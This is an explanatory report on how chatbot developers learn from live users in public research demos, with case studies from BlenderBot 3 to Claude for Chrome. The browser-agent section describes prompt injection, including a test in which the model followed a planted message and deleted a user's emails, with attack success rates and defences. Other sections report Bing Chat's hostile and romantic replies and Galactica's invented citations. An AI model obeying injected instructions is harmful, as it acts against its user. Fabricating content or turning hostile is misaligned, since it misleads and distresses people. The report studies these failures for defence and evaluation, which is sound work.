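# Public research demos of chatbots: collecting training data from live users, and the risks

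## What a public research demo is and how a model learns from its users

A public research demo, also called a research preview, is a prototype that its developer opens to the public partly to learn from how people use it. This report covers demos of chatbots, which are programs that use a language model to converse in text. Live users talk to a chatbot for their own purposes, unlike annotators, whom the developer pays to hold and judge conversations.

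Developers open such demos to find faults, measure how people use the system, and collect training data. Finding faults requires the least work, because engineers can act on a list of reported failures without training a model. OpenAI (2022) hoped for feedback on problems it did not yet know about when it introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview. Measurement also requires records of ordinary conversations, because developers need the total number of responses to interpret the number of complaints. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI's announcement of a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States, described the live demo as the most stringent of the chatbot's safety tests and reported that users flagged 0.16 percent of the responses as rude or inappropriate.

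Collecting training data goes further, because the next version of the model learns from the conversations and ratings. Most of the danger comes from this step, since a user's lies can then change what the model tells everyone else, rather than just wasting an engineer's time. The practice is no longer limited to prototypes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of developers' privacy policies, found that all the developers it covered train on users' chats by default.

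### How a chatbot is made, and where users come in

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Each example changes the weights slightly, and after millions of sentences the model predicts "right" and "around" as likely next words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

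Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond as an assistant by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate those conversations.

Imitation requires someone to write a good response, but recognising one is usually easier. So OpenAI next had trainers rank several responses to the same message, and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times. Preference tuning is the general term for adjusting a trained model to make highly rated responses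 more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, with or without reinforcement learning.

Paid trainers did the ranking in that recipe, but data from live users can enter at every stage:

- In pretraining, transcripts of conversations can join the rest of the text.
- In fine-tuning, the examples to imitate can be users' own messages, corrections that users offer after a bad response, or responses that users liked.
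- The reward model can learn from any feedback signal, meaning anything a user does that the developer counts as a verdict on a response, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint or keeping an edit.
- In reinforcement learning, users' questions can serve as the prompts on which the model practises, and users' reactions can serve directly as the reward.

Developers train current models partly on data from their users. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from people who allow this or who send feedback, and adds that data from employees' use of internal versions may also be included. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the model was not trained on people's use of that model, but was trained on data from the use of other OpenAI products, naming ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.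 Users of a product thus help train the model that will later run in it. Neither document says how much user data went into training, and both also list machine-generated data.

### Once round the loop

A chatbot learns from live users in a cycle. Developers release a model, collect conversations and ratings, filter them, train on what remains, test the result, and release a new version. Meta has described one such cycle in unusual detail. It released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and let users rate each message with a thumbs up or down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback from users who had agreed to share them. In the portion the team analysed, only 31 percent of users had rated anything.

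The team then set apart 60,128 of 227,637 conversations as adversarial because an automatic safety classifier had flagged more than one in twenty of their messages. It also paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge a sample of the messages. It built a reward model from these judgments and the users' ratings, and used it to train the chatbot to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. In a test, evaluators rated 94.4 percent of responses from the new version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3 percent for the old version. Developers can release a version that passes such a test to users, who then rate it too.

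That is a large improvement, but the reward model was trained on crowdworkers' labels as well as live users' thumbs ratings, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of the users' ratings.

### Batches, continuous updating and memory

Meta announced BlenderBot 3 as a chatbot that improves over time, but its weights stayed the same between rounds of training, however much feedback users gave. *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), explains in a footnote to the word "continually" in its title that training would take place "in successive large batches" and that the model would not be updated while people talked to it. The first batch of data for analysis ran from August to November 2022, and the paper on the retrained model appeared in June 2023.

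The interval between updates can be far shorter. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, updates its coding model Composer using users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the whole cycle, including tests, takes about five hours. For an earlier model, Tab, Cursor said it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. These updates still happen in batches, with each Composer update pooling billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from many users, so the training is near-continuous rather than continuous.

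Developers update the model quickly because feedback becomes outdated. A rating judges the output of a particular version of the model, so once the weights change, it describes an earlier version. Engineers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the version of the model now being trained. Slower update cycles make the data less current but give people more time to read conversations before the model changes.

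Memory is different from training, although users may easily mistake it for training. If someone told BlenderBot 3 that their cat was black, the system could save a short note ("I have a black cat") and use it later when talking to that person. This did not change the model's weights or anyone else's conversations. Training changes the weights, and therefore the responses everyone gets, but does not necessarily keep a record of the person whose conversation contributed. A chatbot's ability to remember a user's name is therefore not evidence that it was trained on that user's words. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists the two separately when it describes a temporary mode of ChatGPT that neither creates memories nor supplies training data.

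### Annotators, simulated users and live users

A developer who wants feedback can pay people for it, simulate it, or get it from live users.

Paying annotators gives a developer the most control over human judgments. The developer writes the instructions, chooses the topics, and can have three people judge the same message and take the majority view, as Meta did with its crowdworkers. But every judgment costs money, and the instructions make the data artificial as well as orderly. Shuster and colleagues, who built BlenderBot 3, argued that when researchers decide the distribution of the data, it is unlikely to match the changing wishes of real users.

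Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person. They need only computing time, and a developer can run the same scenario a thousand times with one detail changed. Their weakness is realism, because the model will learn whatever the simulation gets wrong about people. Cursor trains mainly in simulated coding environments and is satisfied with how they reproduce the computer, but Jackson and colleagues observe that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

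Live users provide real conversations and do not charge for them, though the developer still pays for servers and perhaps for advertising. But the developer has little control over these users. They talk about what they like, most of them rate nothing, and some deliberately try to do damage. In practice, developers use both live users and crowdworkers. Meta, for example, had crowdworkers check what live users had said.

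### The case for live users

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that training data should resemble real use. A model does best on input like what it trained on, and people who come to a chatbot for their own reasons talk differently from people paid to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues call it intuitive that the best fine-tuning data comes from actual use or something close to it. The claim can also be tested, and two early systems from Facebook's AI researchers bear on it, one much more than the other.

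The earlier system is the "self-feeding chatbot" of Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. It estimated from the other person's replies whether that person was satisfied. If so, it stored the person's messages as examples to imitate. If the estimate fell below a threshold, it apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and stored the answer as a different kind of training example. From time to time the researchers retrained the model on everything collected. They measured accuracy as how often the model picked the right response from twenty candidates. The extra data raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 percent when added to 20,000 ordinary examples, and from 44.7 to 46.3 percent when added to the full set of 131,000. Newer corrections also helped more than older ones, by a small but statistically significant margin.

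These results show that a chatbot can learn from its own conversations. They don't show whether live users make better teachers, because the people in the "deployment" were crowdworkers told to chat naturally. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation. It compared several types of feedback, but also used crowdworkers. Since "deployment" in this literature doesn't always mean release to the public, it is worth checking who took part in each study.

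In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) deployed LIGHT, a free online game in which each player acted as a character in a medieval fantasy world and talked with another character run by a model. More than 13,000 people played. The researchers ran three rounds of learning, training each new set of models on what players had typed to the earlier ones. They also had an older collection of crowdworkers' dialogues in the same fantasy world for comparison.

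Over the three rounds, accuracy at picking the right response out of twenty rose from 81.6 to 87.6 percent on a test made of players' conversations, but only from 87.1 to 87.7 percent on a test made of crowdworkers' conversations. The players' data helped much more with players, as expected if training data is most useful when it resembles the conversations the model is tested on. Differences in vocabulary may explain the gap. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about the harvest.

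The players' data was also cheaper. Each utterance cost about a fifth as much as a crowdworker's and improved the model more, so reaching the same accuracy with crowdworkers' data cost over eight times as much. That comparison favours the players' data in two ways. It counts advertising as the cost of the data but leaves out the labour of building a game that people would play for free. It also measures accuracy on players' dialogue, which gives an advantage to models trained on players' data, though this is not a problem for a developer whose aim is to serve players. The crowdworkers' data was still useful, since a mixture of the two sources gave better results than the players' data alone.

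The LIGHT researchers also found a difference between models that accuracy scores had hidden. They recorded how often players, who were unpaid and free to leave, started another round after finishing one. This rate was about three percentage points lower for the larger of two models. Crowdworkers who examined a pair of these models found that the larger one contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often, but they marked its lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Their overall scores for the two were almost identical, even though players were less likely to continue with the larger one.

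Data from live users can be realistic and still be bad for a model to imitate. The LIGHT team treated whatever an engaged player typed as an example of a good reply, which made sense because both sides of the game played the same kind of part. People using an assistant give it orders, and they don't want it to imitate them by giving orders back. Users' messages may also be poor. Crowdworkers who judged the BlenderBot 3 conversations rated 83 percent of the chatbot's messages as good, but only 66 percent of the humans'. Live users can show a developer what people ask for, but most chatbots have to learn how to answer from users' reactions.

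Microsoft released Tay in 2016, and Fortune (2022) referred back to it when BlenderBot 3 opened in August 2022. ChatGPT followed that November. By 2026, Cursor was training on production traffic, the everyday use of a commercial product, as often as every five hours.

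## Deciding whether a public release is an acceptable way to learn

Each of these developers could have gone on testing in private. Opening a demo exposes people to faults that the developer has not yet found. Five questions help to decide whether that is acceptable:

1. What can the developer learn only from the public? If staff or paid testers would find the same faults, the wish to learn does not justify a release.
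2. How bad is the worst plausible failure, and can anyone undo it? A user can ignore a rude reply but may never recover savings sent to a fraudster.
3. Who bears the harm? People who try a prototype can stop using it, while people whom it slanders or helps to defraud may never have heard of it.
4. Would a smaller trial teach the same thing?
5. Can the developer see failures as they happen, and withdraw the system soon enough to matter?

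A bad enough answer to the second question rules out an open release, however much the developer would learn. The remaining questions then help the developer choose between smaller trials, or decide whether to run one at all.

### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment, which OpenAI has argued for at length, is the policy of releasing systems in steps and using what each release shows to prepare the next. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI described the demo as the latest step in this policy and credited earlier releases with shaping its safeguards. It asked particularly for reports of harmful outputs that people encountered in ordinary use, without trying to provoke them, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. The request made sense because testers who deliberately attack a system learn little about what happens when someone just wants help with a letter.

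OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that laboratory testing is limited because developers cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore releases systems to a gradually widening group, and runs its most capable models on its own servers so it can watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI as it improves. That may be a good reason to release a product, but it does not show that a developer needs live users to learn, since the same argument would apply even if the developer recorded nothing.

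OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links the policy to a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It now expects gradual improvement, which makes the current system the best available guide to the next one.

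So the argument depends on how well lessons carry over between models. OpenAI concedes in the same document that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also lists alternatives to public release for a model whose risks outweigh its benefits: testing it in a secure setting, giving it only to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

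OpenAI's most recent evidence, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a trial in which a limited group of the company's staff had access to a model that works on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should combine testing before release with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. This is good evidence that developers learn from real use, but all the users were staff, so it supports a small trial at least as much as a public one.

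### Objections and replies

One objection is that a public demo turns its users into test subjects. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and has no interest in improving the next model. Developers can reply that they tell users what they are trying and ask their permission (discussed in the next section), and that every new product has faults its makers did not foresee. This reply is weaker when the risk falls on other people, because a user cannot give permission on behalf of a colleague whose emails the system reads.

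Critics also worry that releases speed up competition, because a popular demo pressures rivals to release their own systems sooner and test them less. Anthropic delayed its first chatbot because of this worry. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

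One reply to the competition objection, suggested by Anthropic's reasoning, is that a release adds little to the race if it adds little to what people can already use. That is plausible for any single follower, but it does not limit the company that releases first. Once one company releases a powerful system, every rival with a similar system can call its own release harmless. Anthropic's restraint also did not keep powerful chatbots off the market, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. We cannot tell from one case whether the delay slowed the race at all.

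Anthropic was also concerned that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. That is a reason to build advanced models, but the early Claude shows that a company can build and study one without opening it to the public. The company then gives up evidence of how strangers would use the model.

The most serious objection is that some harms cannot be reversed. A developer can shut down a website in minutes, but cannot take back text that people have copied from it. Giving out a model's weights is riskier still. After the trouble with its Galactica demo, Meta made researchers fill in a form to get the weights of its next major language model, Llama, which it released on 24 February 2023. About a week later, someone leaked a download link (VentureBeat, 2023). OpenAI keeps its most capable models on its own servers, which largely avoids this problem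 as long as the servers are secure. This does not help with dangerous information that a model has already given to a user.

People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's document partly answers this objection by recommending action before risks fully materialise, but it does not specify how much evidence of safety a model needs.

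If a developer releases a research demo because the chatbot's faults are not yet known, the developer cannot also treat the lack of known faults as evidence that the release is safe.

### How large a trial has to be

A developer can calculate whether it needs a large public or only a few hundred people. Suppose a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, and that conversations are independent. The chance that one conversation avoids the failure is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

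If a failure occurs independently in each conversation with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the developer needs enough conversations to bring that down to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is roughly 3/p.

| How often the failure happens | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed by 1,000 users, each with one conversation a day |
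|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 8 years |

Finding common failures does not require a public release. Users of BlenderBot 3 flagged 0.16 percent of its responses, and testers would probably meet a fault that frequent within 2,000 responses. A small team will probably miss rarer failures. Fifty testers who each hold twenty conversations have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. A thousand volunteers will probably see it within a month, and a trial of that size is still much smaller than a public release.

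By the same arithmetic, the expected number of failures is n times p, so a developer who runs the 3/p conversations should expect about three. Three rude replies are acceptable if they reveal a fault. If the failure could kill someone, no trial of this kind is acceptable, and the developer has to look for it in simulations or with experts who understand the danger.

Running more conversations than are needed to understand a fault multiplies the harm and teaches little more about it. ChatGPT grew much faster than its developer expected. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted a report that the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. If each of them had held one conversation, a 1-in-10,000 failure would have happened about a hundred times.

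According to the same report, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. A waitlist would have let OpenAI limit conversations to the number it was ready to monitor.

The formula is also useful after a trial with no failures. If the trial had n conversations, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Even 3,000 conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about 1,000 failures if a million users had one conversation each.

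This assumes that the developer notices every failure. If people notice and report only a fraction d of failures, the number of conversations needed rises to 3/(pd), where p is the chance of the failure in each conversation. With one failure in a hundred reported, a developer needs three million conversations to be fairly sure of hearing about a 1-in-10,000 failure, and by then it will have happened about 300 times.

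Some harms produce no reports. People who believe a false answer don't complain about it, and people who enjoy flattery may reward it, a problem discussed later with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Other harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, build up over months and can't be seen in any one conversation. People who never used the system may have no way to report how it harmed them.

The people in the trial also have to resemble the people who will use the system later. A month of conversations with paying adult subscribers is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a lonely fourteen-year-old. The assumption of a fixed rate fails with hostile users, because they keep trying until something works and then tell others how to do it, as Tay's did. After the model changes, earlier conversations are also weaker evidence of how it will behave.

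### Bing Chat and the long conversations

Microsoft tested the chatbot in its Bing search engine before opening it to people on a waitlist in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This work began with the underlying model, GPT-4, in the late summer of 2022, and further rounds covered the Bing product itself.

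Microsoft also developed automated tests. One language model played the user, following templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Experts adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.

The preview still exposed an embarrassing fault. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone its designers had not intended. In the best-known case, it told a New York Times columnist during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The overall ratings did not reveal the problem, since 71 percent of the ratings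 on Bing's AI answers were positive.

Microsoft then limited people to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that most people found what they wanted within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of conversations had fifty or more messages. The limit took effect the day Microsoft announced it, which was possible because the chatbot ran on its servers.

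Microsoft argued that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab", and it later called testing in the preview critical to expanding access (2023). The arithmetic supports this only in part. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is very long, and one in a hundred of those goes badly wrong. The failure would occur in one of every 10,000 conversations, so a developer who simply waited for it would need about 30,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it. If Microsoft had told testers to keep talking for two hours, they would have needed only about 300.

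Microsoft learned from the public release that people would do this. It admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Once a developer knows about such a habit, it can study it in private with little effort. Smaller trials can also reveal these habits, but only if someone reads the results. In this case, a smaller trial may already have provided a clue, because someone using an earlier test version apparently posted a hostile exchange with it on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022.

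Although Microsoft called the release a preview, it had users in more than 169 countries. It was defensible because the worst effects seen in the first week were mostly distressing or embarrassing words, and Microsoft could change the system the same day. The same approach would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that could spend users' money.

### AI Test Kitchen and Galactica

Google had been more cautious with LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills* reported that Google's employees tried the demo app first, and that their feedback reduced the number of inaccurate or offensive responses. Google then began releasing the app to small groups of the American public on 25 August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

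The app limited users to exploring an imaginary place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, or talking only about dogs. When Google (2022) announced the app's arrival in New Zealand, it explained that the dog conversation tested whether LaMDA could stay on topic when a user tried to lead it away. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google had already tested the model internally for a year and hired experts to attack it, but warned that its filters had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

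A demo this restricted is a good way to answer a question the developer already has. Google could learn whether LaMDA stuck to the subject of dogs, and a failure would rarely do much damage. But the main reason to release a chatbot to the public is to learn things the developer didn't expect, such as that people want to discuss their marriage with a search engine. The restrictions that made the demo safe also prevented many of these discoveries.

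Three months later, Meta opened Galactica to the public. It was a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers, and Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon found that it invented things. Vice described citations that credited real authors with nonexistent papers, and filters that returned nothing for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS". Gizmodo reported that Galactica had produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and false information about researchers at Stanford University.

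The team paused the demo after three days but kept the models available to researchers, according to its statement in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Meta's leaders gave different reasons for the pause. Joelle Pineau, then its vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company wanted to make sure people were not misled into using the demo. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said that abuse on Twitter had distressed the team.

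Galactica passes the fifth question, since Meta withdrew the demo almost at once. It does badly on the first and the fourth. Invented citations were so common that a few dozen scientists asking about their own fields would probably have found them in a day. It also does badly on the third, because false stories about researchers' work can harm even those who never opened the demo.

ChatGPT opened two weeks later and also produced confident falsehoods. OpenAI had listed this weakness in its announcement, while Pineau thought people had come to Galactica expecting a finished product. She told VentureBeat that Meta had misjudged those expectations, had not provided a guide to responsible use, and would now manage such a release more carefully. The contrast suggests that describing a prototype honestly affects how people receive it. It doesn't show that ChatGPT did less harm, because public anger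 is a poor measure of harm and ChatGPT's falsehoods could soon reach far more users.

### A browser agent with a thousand users

A public release is riskier when the model can act as well as talk. In August 2025 Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model click buttons and fill in forms in a person's web browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model followed instructions in a fake message to delete the user's emails, supposedly for security reasons, without checking first.

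Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a test of 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. New defences cut the attack success rate from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent, and from 35.7 percent to zero on a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers. Anthropic then gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers access, arguing that internal tests cannot reproduce the sites people visit or the attacks they meet there. It blocked the model from financial websites and some other categories of site, made it ask before risky actions such as purchases, and sought testers who did not use their computers for anything safety-critical.

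Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without fully reliable protection. That was the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded when the model acted without asking permission, which was not the default setting. The danger to an ordinary user also depended on how often real web pages contained attacks, which Anthropic wanted the pilot to help it learn about. Still, Willison was right that a known weakness of this size ruled out a wide release. Anthropic agreed and said it wanted the rate much closer to zero first.

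A thousand people may also be too few to learn much about real attacks. If one browsing session in 10,000 contains an attack and 11.2 percent of attacks succeed, the developer would need about 270,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of at least one successful attack. That would take roughly nine months if every user held one session a day. Criminals also have little reason to design attacks for so small a group. A developer can learn a good deal from a pilot of this size about which sites people visit and which permissions annoy them, but tests with hired attackers remain the better way to study attacks.

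Anthropic widened access to the Claude in Chrome extension in stages. In November 2025 it moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. In 2026 it offered the extension on every paid plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the original evaluation succeeded against three newer models, so Anthropic retired that evaluation and used a harder one.

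On the harder test, attacks succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8 percent against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic then added detectors that scan web content for attacks and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against another new model, Claude Fable 5.

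These results show real progress, but not how much of it came from the pilot, because Anthropic also trains its models on attacks from automated systems, hired experts and the monitoring of real use, and reports no separate figure for each. A score of zero can also be weak evidence that a model is secure. Opus 5 resisted every attack on the old test, then failed 3.8 percent of the time on the new one. Even if 123 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate of similar attacks could be as high as 2.4 percent.

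### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first decided not to release it publicly. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

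Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported nearly 50 partners at the start and about 150 more in the later expansion. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said access went first to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. Early access meant they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools.

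The second and third questions are enough to decide this case. A public release would have let attackers exploit flaws faster than anyone could fix them, harming everyone who relied on the software. Anthropic could have shut off the model afterwards, but attackers would still have known about the flaws. The small trial also benefited people who could reduce the danger. However, a trial with about 200 security-minded organisations teaches a developer very little about how the general public would use the model.

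In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's initial decision not to release Mythos publicly with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2. He called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 with no initial public release. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a technology it did not yet understand, whereas Anthropic had evidence of a specific danger.

Anthropic held back its first Claude partly because of how it compared with public systems, so progress by rivals weakened the reason for waiting. Mythos, by contrast, was held back because of what users could do with it, and a rival's release would not make those uses any safer. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic said models this capable needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before general release.

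### Safety frameworks as release rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. These policies focus on severe dangers, such as help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons.

OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its framework governs testing before release and sets criteria that a model must meet. Learning from users belongs to a separate principle, iterative deployment. On this account, learning from users is a reason to release a model, but the model must still meet the framework's criteria, however much OpenAI expects to learn.

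Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The article argues that Anthropic did not meet this requirement when it launched Mythos Preview. Both requirements apply regardless of what the company hopes to learn from users.

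Anthropic stated in the system card that its decision to restrict Mythos did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. The most restrictive release among these cases therefore depended on the company's judgment, and another company with a similar policy might have judged differently.

Policies aimed at catastrophe offer even less guidance on an ordinary chatbot demo. Invented citations and declarations of love fall far below their thresholds, as do most of the bad habits a chatbot can learn from its users. The developer has to set its own limits before release, including how many people to admit and which failures would end the demo.

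## Designing the demo: access, recording and permission

A developer who opens a demo must choose whom to admit, what to tell users, what to record, how users can rate replies, which safeguards to put around the model, and who may use the data afterwards. These choices affect the quality of the data and the safety of the people who supply it. BlenderBot 3 is a good case to study because Meta published its design, a study of its interface and, later, the conversations.

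### Whom to admit and what to tell them

Meta opened its demo to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. It relied on visitors to declare their own age, which Futurism thought was easy to get around. An identity check would keep out more children, but it would also give the developer names and dates of birth it doesn't otherwise need. A developer that relies on self-declared ages should assume that some users are children and design its safeguards for them.

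Publicity also determines who uses the demo. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that this group had far fewer adversarial conversations than the users who came after the launch, and triggered the safety classifier less often. Once the press and social media had covered the demo, many visitors wanted to argue about politics or discuss Facebook and its chief executive. A pilot run before such coverage is therefore a poor guide to launch week. Conversations from launch week are also unrepresentative of ordinary use, so it makes sense to label conversations by date and check whether the early ones differ before training on them.

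Every visitor had to tick a box confirming that they "understand this bot is for research and entertainment only", as Inverse quoted it, and that it was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also pledged to report such statements and not to provoke them on purpose. A banner about the chatbot's faults stayed on screen during the conversation.

The warning was specific and honest. The pledge achieved less, since Meta later classed more than a quarter of the conversations it analysed as adversarial. Meta was also asking curious people not to look for the faults that the demo was meant to find. A developer could instead invite users to mark a conversation as an attempt to break the system, so that engineers could read those attempts separately.

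Users also agreed not to type personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers. That rule is easy to break with a sociable chatbot that remembers facts about its users, because people reveal things in friendly conversation without thinking of them as data. Developers can't rely on the rule, so they also have to remove personal information from the records.

### How the interface changes behaviour

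Meta tested the interface on 40 paid participants, who chatted for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud and then answered questions. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, found that a second voice on the screen, visibly separate from the chatbot, helped by explaining what the system was doing. One participant compared it to a games console that explains the controls the first time someone plays. The voice could tell users that a safety filter had cut off a topic, so that they did not think the chatbot was being rude or stupid.

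Half of the participants saw a simple abstract face next to the chat. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 on average, against 2.5 in the group without the face, and found it somewhat more engaging (3.8 against 3.2). Most said they had hardly noticed the face. With 20 people in each group and thirteen ratings to compare, only the result for emotional awareness is convincing. That result is also a reason for caution, because both groups used the same underlying model. A face may make people friendlier and the data more pleasant, but it can do so by misleading them about what they are talking to.

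### What to record, and how to ask for ratings

BlenderBot 3 showed a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". The box was ticked by default, and users could untick it if they did not want Meta to record a conversation. Meta wrote elsewhere that people "choose to share", which makes sharing sound more deliberate than it was. Still, the design had merits, because the box stayed visible and people could decide for each conversation rather than once for all of them.

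A consent box left unticked by default would give better evidence of permission, but it would collect fewer conversations, and probably less typical ones, because they would come from people who like helping researchers. A box ticked by default also skews the sample, though less. If people untick it when they discuss illness or money, the next model will have the least training data on subjects where bad answers do the most harm.

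A thumbs-down on a message opened a menu of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then apologised in a prewritten sentence and sometimes asked what it should have done better. The extra click is useful because engineers would fix a rude reply differently from a false one. Shuster and colleagues worried that asking for more detail might drive people away, even though detailed feedback had helped most in their tests with crowdworkers.

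Even one click interrupts a conversation. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one participant told Behrooz and colleagues, explaining that any evaluation would have to wait until afterwards. This suggests an awkward bias, in which the conversations that absorb people most yield the fewest ratings. The researchers proposed showing the controls between topics or when the user seems less engaged. (What the ratings turned out to measure is the subject of the next section.)

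### Safeguards between the model and the user

Meta used a safety classifier and a list of suspect words to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the system changed the subject. It used prewritten messages to respond to signs of an intention to self-harm and to medical subjects such as covid.

Changing the subject helps a chatbot avoid harmful replies, but it also makes user feedback less reliable. Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that avoiding sensitive subjects could make replies seem off topic or less engaging. A user who asks a serious question about religion and gets a remark about hobbies may reasonably press "off topic". If the developer trains on that rating without noting that the filter wrote the reply, the training penalizes the model for a sentence it did not produce. Each record should therefore show which part of the system produced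 the message and which version was running.

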